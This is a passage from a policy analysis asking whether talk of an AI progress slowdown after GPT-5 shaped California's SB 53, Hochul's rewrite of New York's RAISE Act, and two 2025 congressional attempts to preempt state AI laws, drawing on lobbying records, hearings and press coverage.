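This public evidence doesn't cover the private bargaining that shaped the final text. A lobbyist may have persuaded someone on Newsom's staff in late August that GPT-5 had made the matter less urgent. None of the private objections that Transformer listed in early September concerned the pace of AI, which is some evidence against this possibility. Overturning the bargaining explanation would require something like a message in which the governor's office asked Wiener to drop the audits because progress had slowed.

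The slowdown narrative almost certainly did not change whether SB 53 became law. Newsom was the pivotal actor, and he had already committed himself in his 2024 veto message, writing, "Safety protocols must be adopted." He then commissioned a report on how to do it, and Wiener based a bill on that report. Newsom's staff helped negotiate the final text before it reached him, so he had ample reason to sign, whatever he thought of GPT-5. The narrative probably did not change the law's contents either, though this is less certain for the audits than for the other amendments. New York's governor, who had a similar bill awaiting her decision that autumn, later adopted much of California's text.

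## New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, eight weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, after four months of talk about a slowdown in AI progress, and only once legislators had agreed to replace most of its text with the text of California's SB 53. The RAISE Act was more open to influence from that talk than SB 53, because Newsom signed a bill that followed his own experts' advice, while Hochul was deciding on a stricter bill that other people had written and could use chapter amendments to change it after the legislature had voted.

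New York governors often leave contested bills until the last days of the year, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), so the six-month wait is not itself a sign that Hochul had doubts. A veto also looked unlikely by the autumn. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported in October that insiders thought SB 53 had made a veto harder to justify and worried instead that Hochul would weaken the bill. So if the slowdown claim had an effect in New York, it would most likely be in the rewrite of the bill.

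### The bill that the legislature passed

Alex Bores, a Democratic Assembly member and former engineer, wrote the bill with state senator Andrew Gounardes. Bores told Transformer that AI companies had not lived up to the spirit of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. He said they were skipping checks and releasing models without the usual safety documents. His complaint was about how companies handled existing models, so it would have applied even if AI progress had stalled.

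The text that passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power. It also covered smaller models that a developer had trained to imitate a frontier model (knowledge distillation), if the training cost more than $5 million. A company had duties under the bill if it had trained at least one such model and had spent over $100 million in total on computing power for them. Its revenue did not matter, so the bill could have reached Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, which Transformer gave as an example of a developer with large training runs and no revenue.

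Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety plan, publish it with redactions, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The theft of model weights or the failure of a technical control counted as an incident even if nobody was harmed, as long as it gave "demonstrable evidence" of a higher risk. The most ambitious provision barred a company from releasing a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by a serious crime that a model committed with no meaningful human intervention.

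Legislators had already softened the bill before they voted. An earlier version on the New York State Senate website required yearly independent audits and protected whistleblowers, but both provisions were gone by June. According to MultiState, Bores's office said existing labour law covered most of the whistleblowing. Industry groups had criticised the audits in a letter in May. The audit requirement was removed at least eight weeks before GPT-5 came out, so the model's disappointing performance evidently did not prompt the change. This also weakens the evidence from California, where the removal of audits was the amendment that best fitted the slowdown narrative.

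### The December rewrite

On Tuesday 9 December, Hochul sent the legislature a "redline", a marked-up copy of the bill with her proposed changes. Two people who had read it told Lapowsky, for the Transformer article *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act…*, that she had crossed out the entire text and substituted SB 53 almost word for word. A Bloomberg Government reporter who saw the proposal also found that it closely matched SB 53 (*NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech*, 2025).

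One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing this version and vetoing the bill. That exaggerates, but it is partly right. California already required the large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, so a copy of SB 53 would mainly have let New York's attorney general punish them as well.

The governor and the sponsors had ten days to negotiate. At first Hochul treated her proposal as a final offer, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors then won back the 72-hour deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They also secured wording changes, such as requiring companies to describe "in detail" how they "handle" a risk, rather than only how they "approach" it, as Hochul had proposed.

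| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal of 9 December | Law as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing power | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
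| Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New oversight office | No | No | Yes |

Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December on the understanding that legislators would replace it. They introduced the chapter amendment in early January, and she signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment draws on California's SB 53, and its opening findings repeat that law's mention of "wildfire forecasting and prevention" as a benefit of AI, this time for New Yorkers (New York State Senate, 2026).

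The new text is weaker than the old one on the points that mattered most to the sponsors, above all the ban on unsafe releases, but some parts are stronger. A frontier developer with little revenue now has to publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents, regardless of what it spent on training. The definition of catastrophic risk now includes a model escaping its developer's control, which the June definition of critical harm did not list. Both additions came with the rest of California's text, so they are little evidence of what Hochul thought about AI progress.

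The provisions that did not come from California are better evidence of Hochul's views, because she had to agree to each of them separately. Large developers must register with the new office every two years and pay its running costs. The office can write rules, and may consider making companies report or publish more than the law requires. From 2028 it must produce a yearly report recommending any changes to the law. California's negotiators had removed the Attorney General's power to change who was covered. Three months later, after much more talk of a plateau, New York gave its regulator room to add to the reporting duties. Hochul probably would not have agreed to this if she had believed there would be little new to report.

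One change does fit a loss of urgency. The amendment postponed the law's effective date from March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it, to 1 January 2027. But the state also needed time to set up an office and write rules. The delay left a smaller gap than it might seem, because SB 53 required most of the same disclosures from the start of 2026.

### The objections before GPT-5

Opponents had set out most of their case before the legislature voted. On 12 May, eight organisations, including NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Software & Information Industry Association, signed a joint letter to legislative leaders (R Street Institute, *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). They called the bill "premature", contrasted its "speculative benefits" with costs that were "all too real", and objected to holding developers liable for "unpredictable or theoretical harms".

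Calling a harm speculative is different from saying that AI progress has stalled, though the two claims sound similar. The first means that nobody has yet shown AI to cause the harm, while the second is a forecast that future models will be about as capable as present ones. The signatories of the May letter apparently considered the harms speculative but expected AI to improve very fast, since they described AI as an industry "in its infancy" and warned that technological progress might make the bill's fixed paperwork pointless. Someone who thinks progress has stalled can also believe that today's models are dangerous enough to regulate.

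The two claims support each other. If models have stopped improving, a harm that hasn't happened yet is less likely to happen later. Anyone who called the dangers theoretical in May could easily have strengthened the argument by citing GPT-5 after its release on 7 August. If the slowdown narrative had entered the lobbying in New York, it would probably have appeared in this argument.

The June letters relied even less on doubts about AI. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents companies and universities that favour open-source models, wrote on 10 June that the bill could amount to a ban on large open models in New York. This is a serious objection because anyone can download and alter an open model, which leaves its developer with little control over misuse and makes a duty to prevent unreasonable risk much harder to meet. The group also attacked the computing threshold, using an argument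 that depends on continued progress. It said developers would need less and less computing power to build more powerful AI, so the bill had "become obsolete before it is even voted on".

NetChoice asked Hochul for a veto on 17 June, five days after the legislature voted. Its director of policy, Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, gave these reasons:

1. The bill adds to a patchwork of state laws on what is really a national matter.
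2. It makes developers liable for what criminals do with their products, which is like blaming a car maker for a speeding driver.
3. Its key terms, such as "unreasonable risk" and "reasonable protections", are too vague for a company to know what they require.
4. Legal uncertainty will divert money from research and cost the United States its lead in "the most important technology of our time".
5. It forces companies to express opinions about the harms of their own products, which may violate the First Amendment.

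None of these depends on how fast AI is improving, except perhaps the fourth, which assumes there is much progress to lose. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and venture capital firms that includes Andreessen Horowitz, also began its campaign in June. It supported regulation of "genuinely high-risk AI applications" but thought this bill and others went much too far, according to Route Fifty's *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025).

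### The lobbying from August to December

The earliest test came on 13 August, within a week of GPT-5's release, when Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, urged Hochul to veto the bill. According to its own summary in *Startup News Digest 08/15/25* (2025), Engine argued that liability for users' behaviour would discourage companies from offering the models, especially open ones, that start-ups depended on. Engine had signed the May letter, which made the same point about liability. The summary does not cite GPT-5 as a reason for a veto.

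The Chamber of Progress came closer to citing a slowdown when it wrote to Hochul that the bill lacked "any demonstrated urgency to act at this scale today". The Chamber was more likely restating an old objection, since it had also signed the May letter, in which it called the bill premature and complained that it lacked a policy rationale. In the autumn of 2025 the phrase could have been a polite hint that AI had slowed down, but Transformer, which quoted it in October, didn't say when the Chamber had sent the letter.

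The American Innovators Network spent the most on reaching the public. Transformer found that the group had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Google showed the network's ads against the RAISE Act more than six million times. Some of the group's Facebook ads included a form letter for readers to send to the governor, and in an ad on X the group warned that "overregulation could wipe out thousands of New York Tech jobs".

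The American Innovators Network made its fullest argument on its campaign page, *PROTECT NEW YORK'S TECH ECONOMY*. It warned against "premature regulation based on hypothetical harms", but it also placed New York "on the cusp of a new era in innovation" and said that AI development was "still growing". Its main factual claim was wrong. The group said that the $100 million threshold counted all of a company's research over its lifetime, so that "every startup will eventually be covered". The bill counted only the final training runs of frontier models, so a start-up that never trained one would never have been covered. The group also warned that more efficient training would bring more companies over the threshold. But the threshold was a sum of money, so cheaper training would let a company build the same model and stay below it.

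In November, the trade groups NetChoice and the American Innovators Network increased the pressure on Hochul to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). The AI Alliance spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on advertisements that may have reached two million people, as Field (2025) reported in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*.

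Opponents found one new argument that autumn, that New York should match California. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported that companies and start-ups were urging Hochul to bring the RAISE Act closer to SB 53. They could not have asked for this in June, when SB 53 did not yet contain safety rules for developers. The lobbyists were therefore willing to adapt their case to events, but they used Newsom's signing of SB 53 rather than the reception of GPT-5.

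What Hochul wrote is stronger evidence than the lobbyists' failure to mention GPT-5. Unlike Hochul, many of the companies behind the lobbyists were raising money on the promise of better models, so they had a reason not to say that progress had stalled.

### The reasons Hochul and the sponsors gave

Hochul explained the rewrite in a short memorandum when she signed the bill. She objected that the legislature's version placed "broad compliance obligations" on large models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She added that the amendments would require companies to publish safety frameworks with "standardized criteria" and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

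Her complaint is essentially Hedger's third objection, which she had received in June. It is a fair criticism of some of the bill, because the ban on unsafe releases depended on the word "unreasonable", and a company could not easily tell which risks that covered. But vagueness doesn't explain why she cut the fines, since $10 million is as specific as $1 million. Nor does it explain why she preferred to define a large developer by revenue rather than by spending on computing power. Her memorandum therefore explains only some of her changes. She could have justified the others by citing the claim that frontier AI had become less urgent, but she did not.

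In public she took the opposite line. City & State reported that she wrote on X that Washington "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI" and that she did. A governor announcing a safety law would be unlikely to say that the danger had receded, so we can learn little from these remarks about what she believed. The memorandum is better evidence because in it she had to justify weakening the bill.

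In their joint press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), the sponsors argued that action was urgent. They claimed a growing consensus among experts that the chance to address severe risks "may close soon". They cited the International AI Safety Report on what "near-future" systems might do, and Bores spoke of "seizing this narrow window". After four months of claims that AI progress was slowing, the sponsors still based their argument on rapid progress and did not defend that premise.

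Other supporters' arguments did not depend on AI continuing to improve. A group of parents, some of whom had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media, wrote to Hochul on 12 December in a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025). They asked her to sign the bill as the legislature had passed it because they were concerned about products already on sale. However, the American Innovators Network had a point when it said that the RAISE Act was not really a law about children's use of chatbots.

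### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores entered the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress in October 2025, while his bill was awaiting the governor's decision. He became the main target of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). Its donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. The group says it supports AI regulation but that Congress should take the lead, according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*.

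The first attack ad appeared in the same week as Hochul's redline. Lapowsky reported that it accused the bill of creating a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" that would "crush innovation". Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, quoted it as also saying that the bill "hands AI to state regulators" and would cost New York jobs and "fail to keep people safe".

None of these lines is a claim that AI had stalled. Leading the Future's organisers argued nearly the reverse, that laws like the RAISE Act would "slow American progress and open the door for China" to win the race for AI leadership. A group funded by people with large stakes in AI was unlikely to tell voters that the technology was disappointing. Still, it was free to choose whatever message would hurt Bores most, and it campaigned on jobs, red tape and China.

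Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. According to Brown and colleagues, groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million to help him, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Lasher had 39 percent to Bores's 35 percent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

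The result is poor evidence that the advertisements worked. More AI money supported Bores than opposed him, and Lasher was the chosen successor of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) rejected the idea that future candidates would shy away from AI safety. In any case, the primary came three months after Hochul signed the final text, so only the threat of the campaign could have influenced her. That threat was already public when she wrote her redline.

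### Why Hochul chose California's text

The wish to match California best explains the rewrite, because it accounts for nearly every change. Hochul took the revenue threshold, the lower fines and the omission of the ban from California's law rather than negotiating each one separately. When she signed, she praised the result as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Tech:NYC (2025), the city's technology lobby, welcomed the law on the same day as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". Opponents had complained of a patchwork since before GPT-5, but they had no model for her to copy until September.

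Hochul's motives are less clear than her actions, but copying a law that Newsom had already defended looks more like a politician's search for a safe position than simple obedience to donors. There are reasons to suspect that money influenced her. Dayen reported that Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill and backed Leading the Future, had each recently held fundraisers for her. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that "the super PAC scared her". But Bores had also held a fundraiser, which brought in $250,000 for Hochul, and her spokesperson said that donations had no effect on government decisions. Hochul also went further than some of the lobby had asked. According to Lapowsky's sources, Tech:NYC had preferred parts of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and her redline ignored those preferences.

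Hochul also had an electoral reason to sign a milder version of the bill. She was running for another term in November 2026, and a poll cited by Transformer found that 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the bill, so a veto would have been unpopular. Signing the original bill would have angered people who could pay for advertisements against her. She would have had the same incentive to compromise if GPT-5 had been a major success.

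President Trump's order against state AI laws is a weaker explanation for the rewrite. He signed it on 11 December, two days after Hochul sent her redline, although he had announced that it was coming. If the order had frightened her, she should have conceded less to the sponsors afterwards, but the terms became stricter between 9 and 19 December. The order may well have made her keener to sign something, since it let a Democratic governor present the law as an act of defiance.

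Hochul also had a record of siding with business on bills that had nothing to do with frontier AI. In the same weeks, she vetoed a health privacy bill that companies had criticised as unworkable, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*. Gounardes had last seen lobbying as intense as that over the RAISE Act two years earlier, on a bill about children and social media.

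The slowdown narrative did not stop Hochul from signing, and given these explanations, it probably did not shape the terms on which she signed. I am less sure of this than in Newsom's case, because Hochul alone controlled the rewrite, worked on it in private, and gave a reason that explains only part of it. The narrative could also have affected New York's law indirectly, since most of the final text came from SB 53. Any effect it had on California's September amendments would have carried over, even if nobody in Albany believed that AI had stalled.

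## Two attempts in Congress to block state AI laws

Republican leaders in Congress tried twice in 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws. If either attempt had succeeded, it would have threatened both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. On 1 July, five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5, the Senate rejected the first attempt, a ten-year moratorium in the budget bill. The second attempt, to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill (the NDAA), lasted from November to 2 December. Congress therefore considered much the same idea before and after the slowdown claim spread. If Transformer's forecast was right, the second attempt should have been easier.

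### A ten-year ban in a budget bill

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released the moratorium in May as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred states and cities from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" for ten years, according to Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025). The House exempted criminal laws and laws that made AI easier to use, but offered no federal rules to replace those it wanted to suspend.

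The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes (The Texas Tribune, 2025). But the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget out of these bills. The House had attached the ban to $500 million for the Commerce Department to update its own AI and computer systems. Weil wrote that it "strains credulity" to call a decade of preemption a necessary condition of that spending (*The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, 2025).

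Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore had to make the ban look like a budget measure. His first draft mentioned a federal programme that pays for broadband, but the ban still applied to every state, even those that took none of the money, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a report for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, raised concerns. Cruz then tied the ban more closely to the money, so that states that kept enforcing their AI laws would lose broadband funds. His text of 25 June also renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause".

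It remained unclear how much money a state stood to lose. Cruz said that only $500 million in new funding was at stake. Arnold and Bullock (2025) warned in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that the plain wording also affected the existing programme, worth about $42 billion. If a state risked losing only a share of the $500 million, California and New York might give up the money and regulate anyway, as Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* pointed out in late June. So even if Cruz had won, he might not have stopped SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

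### The coalition against the moratorium

Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states opposed the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reported that labour unions, religious organisations, conservative pundits and more than 100 groups that campaign for consumers and children also opposed it.

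Several Republican senators objected too. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky reportedly asked the majority leader, John Thune, to remove the provision. Transformer counted three more Republicans who were unhappy with it and two who were unsure. According to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025), some Republicans thought their own states had good AI laws and disliked putting popular broadband grants at risk.

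At the end of June, Cruz briefly won Blackburn over. They agreed to shorten the pause from ten years to five and to exempt state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, images and likenesses, according to Axios' *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025). Much of the coalition was still dissatisfied. In a statement that the Senate Commerce Committee published, the AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, called the new version "dangerously worse than the original" in one respect. The Writers Guild of America East told supporters to phone their senators and demand that they remove the whole provision.

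Blackburn backed out during a 27-hour session of votes and joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voting against it.

The total overstates how many senators disliked the idea, since Cruz must have voted to remove his own provision. He had already lost and had nothing to gain by showing how few allies he had left. *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* (Andrews) reports that Cruz blamed outside interests for the collapse of the deal. Alvarez opposed the moratorium but warned against reading the vote as near-unanimous opposition to a ban on state AI laws, and attributed the defeat to poor drafting and the need to satisfy the budget rules. The six Republicans who had objected in June are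 a better measure of firm opposition within the party. Their votes were enough to remove the moratorium, since all the Democrats opposed it and only four Republicans had to join them.

### What the two sides argued before GPT-5

Opponents talked mostly about harms that existing AI could cause. In the excerpts her office published from her 29 June speech, Cantwell spoke of fraud, children's safety and self-driving cars (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Shines a Light on the Ugly in Republicans' Big Beautiful Bill*). Blackburn warned in a press release that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (*Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill*, 2025). The Republican governors also argued for states' rights, writing that removing a state's power to regulate AI without a proper public debate was "the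 antithesis of what our founders envisioned".

None of this depends on whether models will keep improving, since people can already use AI to fake a singer's voice or defraud a pensioner. Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon came somewhat closer to the worries behind the frontier laws. In *AI Civil Rights Act* (Merkley, 2025), a floor speech of 3 June, he complained that the House had banned state regulation without any plan of its own to address AI's risks.

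Supporters argued that the more than 1,000 AI bills states had filed in 2025 could lead to conflicting rules, and that the burden could help China overtake the United States. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, said it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements for the moratorium.

The governors accepted that AI mattered in the competition with China, but said "America should not sacrifice the health and safety and prosperity of its people". Cantwell used the competition with China as an argument against the moratorium, saying it would take away states' power to act against Chinese companies such as DeepSeek.

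Only an earlier version of the plateau argument could have influenced this vote, and I found no sign of one in Blackburn's statement or Cantwell's published remarks. Supporters of the moratorium had a reason to avoid the argument, because if AI had stopped improving, the US would have much less to gain from beating China and so less reason to suspend state laws.

### The September hearing

Soon after the Senate vote, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to try again. "We're still gonna work it," he said, according to Inside Privacy. In September, Cruz published a framework for AI legislation that included preemption, and a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on whether Congress should override state AI laws.

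That two-hour hearing took place on 18 September, six weeks after GPT-5's release. The transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), shows that no member or witness said aloud that AI progress had slowed, though the hearing was a natural occasion to say so.

Kevin Kiley, a California Republican who supported a national framework, said that AI "continues to accelerate in capability, in an exponential way". He cited leading models' gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which most experts had expected to come years later. Kiley used this rapid progress to argue for preemption. He doubted that a legislature that struggled with roads, dams and forests should regulate the most powerful technology in human history, especially when "we only get one shot".

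Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, made a similar argument. He said that AI had made it easier to create biological weapons and that defences had not kept up. Because such threats concern the whole country, he thought only the federal government should regulate how companies train frontier models. He also warned that one state's rules would in practice apply everywhere, since no company would spend a billion dollars training a separate model for California.

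Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wanted Congress to override state rules on frontier models before any other state rules. In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025), he argued that state officials lacked technical expertise and access to classified intelligence, and that the race with China was "just getting underway". He also quoted Governor Hochul, who had said the week before that differing state rules were not "a model for inspiring innovation". Her remark is consistent with the conclusion that she later rewrote the RAISE Act mainly to match California's law.

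Kiley and Frazier did not fit the pattern behind Transformer's forecast. They expected rapid progress and took the dangers seriously, but concluded that states should stay out. Neither was hostile to the content of SB 53, which was then awaiting Newsom's signature. Kiley saw "some decent ideas" in it, and Frazier called it the "least bad" state bill on AI development that he had seen. Their disagreement was about which government should act. If they had come to believe that AI had stalled, they would have had one less reason to support preemption.

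The opposing witness, Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, said that AI was sure to cause harm but that nobody could know in advance how, so it would be reckless to stop states from responding. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, asked him about a hypothetical in which one state required tests in 27 specific areas and another required 35. Richards conceded that complying would be "very challenging" and said he would welcome a sensible federal law that replaced state rules, but he objected to broad preemption.

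The main disagreement was therefore about what Congress would put in place of state laws. Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, compared AI with child labour and pollution. Congress eventually passed national laws on both, but did not begin by overriding existing state laws. Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, said a broad ban could also block ordinary negligence lawsuits, such as those parents had brought against chatbot companies after their children died. Darrell Issa, the Republican chair, agreed that preemption "without a solution" would "not be well received". Republican leaders still tried it in November, and it was poorly received, as he had predicted.

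### The attempt to use the defence bill

Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the second attempt in public. On 17 November, news came out that House Republican leaders were considering putting preemption in the NDAA. Trump supported the idea on Truth Social the next day. According to Alvarez, Trump wrote that AI investment had made the American economy the "hottest" in the world and that overregulation by states threatened it. Supporters of the July moratorium had also based their case on a booming industry.

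Cruz's role is harder to trace. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* named him and Scalise as politicians who had twice pushed for preemption without a meaningful federal standard, but it was Scalise who explained the NDAA effort to reporters and later announced its failure.

Insurance Journal (2025) reported that David Sacks, at the White House, supported the technology companies lobbying for the provision. Trump endorsed it soon after Nathan Leamer visited the White House, according to Transformer. Leamer runs a group that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman finance.

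The Trump administration wanted to preempt state AI laws before GPT-5 came out. It had supported the first moratorium, and on 23 July Trump called for "one commonsense federal standard that supersedes all states". Sacks is the most plausible link between the slowdown claim and this policy, because he called AGI "overhyped" in August and was working to block state AI laws in November. His doubts about AGI may have made him more comfortable with the policy, but they can't have been the reason the White House adopted it.

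MacKenzie pointed out in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* that neither the House nor the Senate had put preemption in its version of the NDAA, and that Scalise did not publish a text. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025) described the proposal as another ten-year ban, but that is uncertain without a published text. Members also couldn't tell which state laws would survive, so opponents could assume the worst.

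Many of the same people objected again. Republican Governors Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed the measure, as did Republican Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Two leaders of the National Conference of State Legislatures, from Illinois and Montana, asked for "partnership, not preemption" (S&P Global, 2025). Hawley publicly welcomed House leaders' decision to drop the plan.

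On the left, the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted by a supermajority to oppose any such language in the NDAA. It cited inaccurate facial recognition, deepfakes and teenagers who had killed themselves after chatbots validated their thoughts of self-harm. In a letter released by Representative Ross's office (2025), a group of House members wrote that the ban would wipe out state laws that protect women and girls from AI-assisted harassment.

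Opponents also attacked the argument about China. The New Republic said Sacks contradicted himself by wanting to sell more advanced chips to China while saying that state laws endangered America's lead. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, doubted that Meta's lobbying had much to do with national security, since the company was mostly building tools for short AI videos. His criticism of Meta is fair, but it doesn't address the claim that conflicting state rules could slow companies whose models matter for defence.

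On 2 December, Scalise conceded, telling reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit" but that leaders were "looking at other places". PYMNTS carried a longer version of his remarks, in which he said that preemption needed "a separate coalition". His explanation is plausible, because the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate and he needed to keep the Democrats who would otherwise support the defence budget.

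### Looking for the influence of the slowdown claim

The public arguments changed little between the two attempts. The last column of this table shows which arguments would be weaker if AI progress had stalled.

| Argument | Before GPT-5 | After GPT-5 | Weaker if AI had stalled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| For preemption: state laws form a patchwork | Industry groups | Issa, Thierer, Trump | Slightly |
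| For preemption: the United States must beat China | Industry groups | Issa, Thierer | Yes |
| For preemption: frontier risks are a national matter | Not prominent | Kiley, Frazier | Yes |
| Against: children need protection | Blackburn, Cantwell | Progressive Caucus, Raskin | No |
| Against: states have a right to regulate | Republican governors | State legislatures' association, Raskin | No |
| Against: creators need protection | Blackburn, Writers Guild | Little heard | No |
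| Against: states must be free to meet future dangers | Merkley, in part | Richards, Alvarez | Yes |

If AI progress had really slowed, most arguments against preemption would still have applied, but supporters would have lost much of their argument about China. A legislator who became convinced that AI had levelled off therefore had no clear reason to start supporting preemption. At most, they might have cared less about losing SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which were a small part of what was at stake.

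If the claim that AI progress had stalled had helped preemption, some of the July opponents should have softened their opposition by December. There was no second vote, but the best-known Republican critics did not change their positions. Hawley and Sanders opposed both attempts. Transformer had expected Greene to oppose the first, and she opposed the second.

If the claim that progress had stalled had made members of Congress worry less about frontier models, they would also have asked for fewer federal safeguards in return for preemption. Instead, supporters of preemption ended up offering more. Towards the end of the second attempt, Leamer endorsed a federal framework that, in Transformer's view, people would have considered far too broad six months earlier. Transformer concluded that preemption without a real federal substitute was "dead in the water".

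Opponents also still worried about future models. In a report published two days after the news about Scalise's plan, Alvarez argued that a ten-year freeze was especially dangerous because industry leaders expected AGI within that decade. In the autumn of 2025, this argument could have failed with readers who thought AGI had become a joke. Alvarez made it in passing and did not defend the forecast, which suggests that Alvarez expected a policy audience to take it seriously.

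The slowdown claim did not change the result of either attempt. The first ended too early for the claim to affect it, and the second failed even though the claim should have made preemption easier to pass. The claim could still have encouraged Republican leaders to try again, but they had plenty of other reasons. Guthrie had already promised in July that there would be a second attempt, and Newsom had since signed SB 53. Quartz (2025) reported that Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology companies had spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year. Tillis, the only senator who had voted to keep the moratorium, told Quartz that the AI industry was "sort of operating as one".

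The claim might also have had the opposite effect, by making members less willing to do favours for an industry that had oversold its products, but opponents did not make this argument. Their new argument that autumn was that chatbots had harmed children. Parents had described the harm to a Senate committee two days before the House hearing, and several of them sat in the audience while Raskin read out their children's names. The harm to children is enough to explain any hardening of the opposition.

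### Public opinion

More than half of Americans considered AI a major threat to society in a June 2025 poll by the Pew Research Center, according to Quartz. This helps explain why a ban on state laws was hard to defend, but it doesn't measure support for preemption, because a person can fear AI and still want the federal government to regulate it. The poll also predates GPT-5, so it can't show whether that model's disappointing launch made people less worried. Transformer argued in December that the backlash against AI was still growing and that the industry wanted preemption quickly because its position was getting worse.

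The New Republic went further and called the state laws "overwhelmingly popular", citing the 99 to 1 vote. The vote is weak evidence of that, because Cruz voted with the majority. The New York poll on the RAISE Act is more direct evidence of support for a frontier AI law, but it covered only one state and did not show whether people wanted Congress to leave such laws alone.

### Why the comparison is imperfect

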